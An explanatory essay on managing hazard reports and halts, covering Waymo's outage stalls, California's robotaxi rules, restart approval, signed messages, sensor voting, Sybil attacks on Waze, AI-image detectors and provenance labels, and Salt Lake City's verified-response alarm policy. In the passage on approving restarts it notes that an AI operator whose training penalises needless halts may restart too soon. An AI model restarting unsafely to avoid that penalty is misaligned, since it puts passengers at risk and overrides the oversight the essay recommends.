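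It is hard to calculate how close Waymo normally runs to its limit because its request rate isn't public. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. If 829 cars each sent a request every five minutes, the assistants would receive about 166 a minute, plus requests from other cities.

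Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" and said it didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars (Fortune (2025)). This is partly supported by Waymo, which said it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and was now adapting them to its current scale. A precaution that causes few problems with a few dozen cars can block streets when hundreds use it at once.

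The requests also had a common cause, so once staff knew that a whole district had lost power, separate requests about each junction gave them little new information. Waymo now sends its cars outage information, which avoids many of these requests. According to its filing, a sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert so staff can respond sooner.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that it had created a triage system and given its hotline staff more training. It declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond. An operator may have to triage cars in groups, because some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, according to Stanford CIS. Answering the car at the front first might free several behind it.

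California has since set firmer standards. Since July 2026, it has required driverless-car companies to have a person answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. From July 2028, another law, SB 1246, will require companies to notify cities of outages that affect their cars, send a technician on request and report their response times. If a car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, the company can be fined up to $10,000, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*.

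An earlier draft of that law required companies to notify emergency officials of any event that might affect "multiple autonomous vehicles". The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that this could overload the officials with notices of minor incidents and leave them less available for other work.

Waymo aimed its changes mostly at power cuts, and knowing that a district has no electricity doesn't help a car decide whether it can drive through a flood. In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

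### Deciding when to restart

An operator can set a halt to expire unless somebody renews it. California does this with emergency orders that keep driverless cars out of an area. Each order must state an initial duration, which an official may extend, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving an order.

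The California DMV announced that cars must stay out "for the duration of the incident", but the detailed rules are narrower. The *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition to match the law, so the order lasts for the initial period or any extension. If a fire outlasts the official's estimate and nobody extends the order, the cars may return while crews are still working.

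A halt order that expires won't keep a street closed for weeks if someone forgets to lift it. Expiry also limits what a forger can achieve with one message, since prolonging the halt requires another. It suits hazards that usually end on their own, such as a small drone whose battery lasts half an hour.

If a halt over a report of a broken bridge expires without an inspection, the report is still as likely to be true as it was before. At a probability of 1 in 500, running the trains then has an expected loss of £20,000, twice the cost of the halt. Similarly, a timer that automatically restored power after one of PG&E's shutoffs could start a fire wherever the wind had damaged a line.

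If a hazard can persist, the timer should alert a senior controller instead of restarting the trains. The operator's designers also need to decide what happens if the controller doesn't answer. The bridge should normally stay closed, but a water company might need to restore some pressure for firefighters while telling people not to drink the water, because keeping the supply off becomes more dangerous with time.

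Another safeguard is to let the operator halt on its own but require someone else to approve the restart. An AI operator whose training penalises needless halts may restart too soon, and so may a company that loses money while stopped. Waymo can't lift its freeway ban itself. The restriction stays until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and Waymo says it is working with the DMV and other officials to resume.

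Extra approvals also take time. Driverless taxi companies need permits from both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. In January 2026, the commission asked whether its staff should be able to reinstate a suspended permit after the DMV had done so. Waymo supported this and wanted a more formal process only in unusual cases. Waymo has an obvious interest in restarting quickly, but a second review justifies the delay only if the reviewers might find something the DMV missed.

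An inspector who approves an AI operator's restart after reading only the operator's own summary will probably repeat any mistake the operator made. An inspector who looks at the bridge, or at least at readings the operator didn't select, can catch the error. Someone also has to be available at 3 a.m., or a halt that needed to last only ninety minutes could last until morning.

Restarting in stages limits the damage if the approval turns out to be wrong. Waymo resumed its service the day after the outage but left out the areas that were still without power. A railway that had closed a hundred bridges because of the same suspected fault could reopen the ones engineers had inspected and keep the others shut.

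## How can false reports be made harder to send without silencing true ones?

A railway that received fewer false reports would need fewer halts, checks and restarts. But most measures that make lying harder also make it harder for an honest person to report a hazard. If the operator of the imaginary bridge would otherwise halt for every report, such a measure is worthwhile only if it blocks at least 999 false reports for each true one it blocks.

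### Signed messages

A digital signature lets the operator check who sent a message. A track worker's phone or a strain gauge holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a code from each message. The operator checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone without the secret key wrote or changed the message. Signatures would have made it much harder for strangers to stop Polish trains by radio. They would also block anyone who impersonates the employee in charge and tells a train to speed up. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) describes a similar scheme for cars, in which each car signs the record of its route so that no other car can claim it.

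A signed report can still be false, because a broken gauge signs its wrong readings and a thief can use a stolen phone until somebody cancels its key. Honest staff will also sometimes fail the signature check, for example because a certificate has expired. The operator should therefore treat a warning that fails the check like a call from the public rather than discard it.

A passer-by who sees a broken rail has no key to sign a report and is unlikely to register for one on the spot. In the five-year record used earlier for the bridge, the public sent 3 of the 5 true reports. An operator that halted only for signed reports from track workers would gain £3.5 million a year instead of £5.0 million, so ignoring the public loses money as long as the public is honest. Signatures are still worth having, because the operator would keep the £3.5 million even if forgers flooded the public channel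 until it was useless. American level-crossing rules also separate officials from the public, but by job instead of by key.

### Requiring a second source

The operator could also wait until independent sources agree. Suppose it can check each report against a camera, a strain gauge and a tilt sensor. Each wrongly signals damage 5% of the time when the bridge is sound and misses damage 10% of the time when the bridge is broken.

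If the operator requires two out of two, both must be wrong for a needless halt, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. But it misses the hazard unless both detect it, which gives a miss rate of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If it requires two out of three, the rates are

needless halts: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

missed hazards: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Here is what each rule would gain from 500 honest reports a year, one of them true, if the checks were free and immediate:

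| Rule for halting | False reports acted on | Real hazards missed | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 5% | 10% | £8.74 million |
| Two out of two | 0.25% | 19% | £8.08 million |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 1% | £9.40 million |
| Two out of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | £9.67 million |

Requiring a second sensor to confirm damage nearly eliminates needless halts, but it leaves the railway worse off than relying on one, because a failure in either sensor can block a true warning. With two sensors, the operator should halt when either reports damage. If there is a third, it is reasonable to wait for two to agree, because one failure no longer blocks a true warning.

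Requiring two human witnesses hinders honest reporters much more than forgers. Someone walking past a rural bridge at 3 a.m. can't produce a second witness. If only a third of real hazards have two witnesses, the rule blocks reports of the other two thirds, while a forger can satisfy it by sending another message from a different account.

### One sender with many identities

The voting arithmetic fails if one person controls several voters. A forger with two of the three votes can make a two-out-of-three rule halt the trains at will, so the 0.7% becomes 100%. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

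Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested false reports on Waze, a navigation app that uses data from its users' phones to detect traffic jams and accidents. They simulated 1,000 cars from a single server and had them move slowly along an empty Texas highway at night. Waze showed a traffic jam within five minutes and kept showing it for the rest of the hour-long test. The app also gave extra weight to the speed that most cars reported, so fake cars could outweigh real ones if they were in the majority.

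False accident reports that the researchers entered in Waze also appeared on Google Maps, which copied them without checking. A driver who looked at both apps would have seen two reports from one source. Waze removed an accident after two users in a row marked it as "not there", so someone with many accounts could presumably have erased true warnings too. Waze may have changed since, but an AI operator that judges reports by counting accounts has the same weakness.

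Cars that broadcast hazard warnings directly to each other can have stronger protection against false ones. According to *CATS* (2025), a trusted central authority can give each car certified identities, with pseudonyms to protect the driver's privacy. But *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) considers an attacker who holds several valid pseudonyms and passes the authentication check while posing as many cars. An authority can cancel the pseudonyms, though according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a car may meet the attacker and drive out of range before the cancellation arrives.

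Giving every car one permanent identity would make fake cars easier to detect, but would also let others track honest drivers. Wang and colleagues showed that this risk is realistic by using Waze to track one of their own test devices across Los Angeles. They propose instead that pairs of phones occasionally confirm over Wi-Fi that they are near each other, which worked 98% of the time for cars less than 80 metres apart on a highway. Fake cars can't meet real ones, so they end up with few links outside their own group. But someone who has just installed the app also has few links, and might have trouble getting a true warning accepted.

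An operator could count all the anonymous messages about a bridge as one source until independent evidence distinguishes them. That source can still justify a halt by itself, so the rule doesn't weaken the first honest report. The operator can then look for a second source among its own sensors, which a forger can't multiply by opening accounts.

### Can people or models recognise a fake picture?

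In some tests, models are now better than people at recognising AI-generated pictures. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults. The adults judged 85% of portraits correctly, with accuracy falling from 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), however, notes that people's accuracy often approaches chance as generators improve.

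To estimate how many honest photographers a model would silence, an operator needs its error rate on real pictures as well as its overall accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI portraits but also called 22.7% of the real ones fake. GPT-5.6 Sol called only about 1.5% of the real portraits fake but missed about 13% of the AI ones. At these error rates, a railway that discarded every picture its model called fake would lose more than a fifth of the real ones with Claude Fable 5 and very few with GPT-5.6 Sol.

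Pictures that circulate as evidence of real events are harder to judge than clean portraits. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images of this kind and 638 genuine photographs. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs, while another wrongly flagged nearly half. At least three quarters of the detectors missed the same 37% of fakes, so consulting several detectors is much less useful than consulting several independent sensors.

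A 60% detector wouldn't help much against determined forgers. If every report came with a picture and the operator ignored every report the detector flagged, committing to a fixed rule would gain the operator about £60,000 a year, compared with £25,000 without the detector. Detectors also go out of date. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the detector B-Free was 98.9% accurate on images from an old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 72.1% on those from GPT-Image-2.

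Small edits are especially difficult to detect. Yu and colleagues include a photograph from which somebody edited out two parked vehicles before submitting it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. An operator should therefore be even warier of a picture that shows an undamaged bridge than of one that shows a damaged bridge, because a false all-clear could send a train onto real damage.

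A model could compare the picture with records of the bridge, perhaps by counting its arches or checking which side the damage is on. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that models still make mistakes in this sort of task. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, though none was about detecting fakes. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%.

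The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so such mistakes are now uncommon. But extra thinking time does little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased the share of question groups it answered correctly every time by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. An operator that is unsure how many arches it can see would gain more from another camera angle than from thinking longer.

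Even a perfect detector of AI images couldn't establish whether the bridge is broken. A hoaxer can send a genuine photograph of another bridge, or an old one of the same bridge. An honest passer-by can send a real picture that their phone has brightened with AI, and Yu and colleagues instructed the general-purpose models to count AI enhancement as fake. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect most media to contain some AI-based changes in the near future. The operator should use a detector to help decide what to check next, but shouldn't block a report on its result alone.

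### What provenance labels can show

Some cameras and image generators attach a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. The main standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a valid signature can show the record hasn't changed since signing, but not that the scene is real.

The current system can't reliably guarantee even a picture's record of its origin. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that they could change a picture's displayed time, and the location recorded by a Google Pixel 10 Pro, without the checking tools noticing. A forger might use this to make a real photograph of a broken bridge elsewhere appear to have been taken in Lancaster. In another case, Nikon cancelled a camera's certificate after somebody used the camera to sign an AI image, but an Adobe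 tool still accepted the signature months later. Genuine pictures can also fail the check. An image from Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

A missing label is weak evidence that a picture is forged. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots and most uploads remove these labels. Suppose 5% of genuine pictures and 1% of forged ones arrive with a valid label. A valid label then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by five, but a missing one reduces them by only 4%. An operator that ignored unlabelled pictures would lose 95% of the genuine ones.

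Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes an AI copy of a genuine photograph and then presents the copy as evidence that the original is fake. A saboteur could use this to discredit a genuine photograph of damage.

### Burglar alarms in Salt Lake City

Some US cities have tried requiring someone to confirm a burglar alarm before the police respond, a policy called verified response. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan report in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (2020) that 94% to 99% of police responses to burglar alarms are to false ones. Salt Lake City allowed each owner four free false alarms and charged $100 for each one after that, but its police still answered 9,439 alarms in 2000, of which only 64 were genuine. From 1 December that year, the police responded only after somebody, usually a private guard, had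 confirmed signs of a break-in.

| Year | Alarms police answered | Genuine ones | Minutes to reach the most urgent calls | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 | 9:02 | 2,244 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 12:04 | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 11:12 | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 5:32 | 2,512 |
| 2005 | 577 | 5 | 4:10 | 2,172 |
| 2015 | 307 | 3 | 5:53 | 2,018 |

Call-outs fell immediately and stayed down. Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* says the change freed 8,482 officer hours in its first year. Police also responded faster to urgent calls, but this is harder to attribute to the policy because most of the improvement came a year later and roadworks may have eased traffic. However, the number of patrol officers fell over the same period, which should have slowed responses.

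The effect on burglary is uncertain. Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted mix of cities that had not adopted the policy, and estimated a 26% reduction in burglaries. They had only nine cities to draw on and don't claim that the policy caused the fall. Burglaries rose by 16% between 2000 and 2002, and alarm companies' lobbyists used the city's figures to argue against the policy elsewhere. But American City & County's *Salt Lake Police Cut False Alarms By 90 Percent* says that some of the burglaries recorded in 2001 were really shoplifting and other thefts, and that burglary fell by 1.9% without them.

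*Verified Response Law Isn't Working* (2006), a SecurityInfoWatch column by an alarm-monitoring professional, argued that verified-response laws do little to reduce crime or make people feel safer. The alarm industry had an interest in the outcome, since new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62%. That fall may also have reduced true reports, because a building without an alarm can't send one.

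The table shows that police answered 64 genuine alarms in 2000 and 5 in 2001, which may be another drawback of the policy. Guards may have reported confirmed break-ins as ordinary crimes, which would remove them from the alarm figures, or some break-ins may have gone unanswered. Guards typically arrived in 6 to 15 minutes, while the police had taken about 40, so many victims probably got help sooner. In Sandy Springs, Georgia, which has a similar policy, video of a break-in led to three arrests while police were also searching for a missing child, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. An official there said he knew of no actual crime that police had failed to attend.

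Salt Lake City exempted panic, robbery and duress alarms, which a person sets off deliberately, from its confirmation requirement, even though about 99% of them were false too. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends banning alarm companies from relabelling ordinary burglar alarms as duress alarms, since companies could otherwise use the exemption to avoid confirming them.

Verified response suits burglar alarms because sending police to unconfirmed alarms achieved little. Police estimated that each visit cost $60, which works out to about $8,800 for each genuine alarm in 2000, and they usually arrived too late to catch anyone. On the imaginary bridge, halting for every report saves about twice what it costs, so a railway should stop or slow the trains while somebody checks. The railway could still copy verified response's cheap, fast check and its exception for emergencies.

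### Fines, prosecution and who pays

Cities can charge for false burglar alarms because they know who owns each alarm. Montgomery County's fees rise from $25 for a home's second false alarm to $1,000 for its fifteenth, according to Governing. Salt Lake City's police found that permits, warnings, fines and suspensions had only a modest effect before the city adopted verified response, under which police respond only to alarms that have been verified. Fines may still help that policy work. In Broomfield, Colorado, where police rarely impose them, false alarms fell by only 7% in the two years after the policy began, compared with 97% in Milwaukee.

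Charging members of the public for honest mistakes about a bridge would be dangerous, because it would deter true reports too. When only one report in 500 is true, somebody who sees an odd crack and phones the railway is almost certain to be wrong, so even a £20 fine would give most people a good reason not to call. Fees are more reasonable for a company whose faulty sensor keeps sending false warnings, because the company can repair the sensor.

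Punishing only people who knew their report was false does much less harm to honest reporters, as long as they trust the authorities to recognise a mistake. It raises the forger's cost, k, only if the police catch enough forgers. At the 2024 Indian rate of about one arrest for every twenty cases, a fine of 100,000 rupees after every arrest would cost the average hoaxer only about 5,000 rupees. Catching more hoaxers would deter them without making it riskier to report a real hazard.

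After the Lancaster hoax, CMS asked who should pay for shutdowns, inspections and refunds caused by misinformation, and left the question open. A court could order a forger to pay, but many forgers are anonymous or couldn't afford it. People who shared the forged picture in good faith are easier to find, but making them pay would discourage people from sending true warnings.

Salt Lake City moved much of the cost of checking alarms from taxpayers to alarm owners, which is fair because the owners benefit from their alarms. A warning about a bridge mostly benefits the passengers, so the railway should pay when an honest warning turns out to be wrong. But the managers who set the halt threshold have a reason to set it too high if they must pay for needless halts from their own budget while an insurer pays for accidents.
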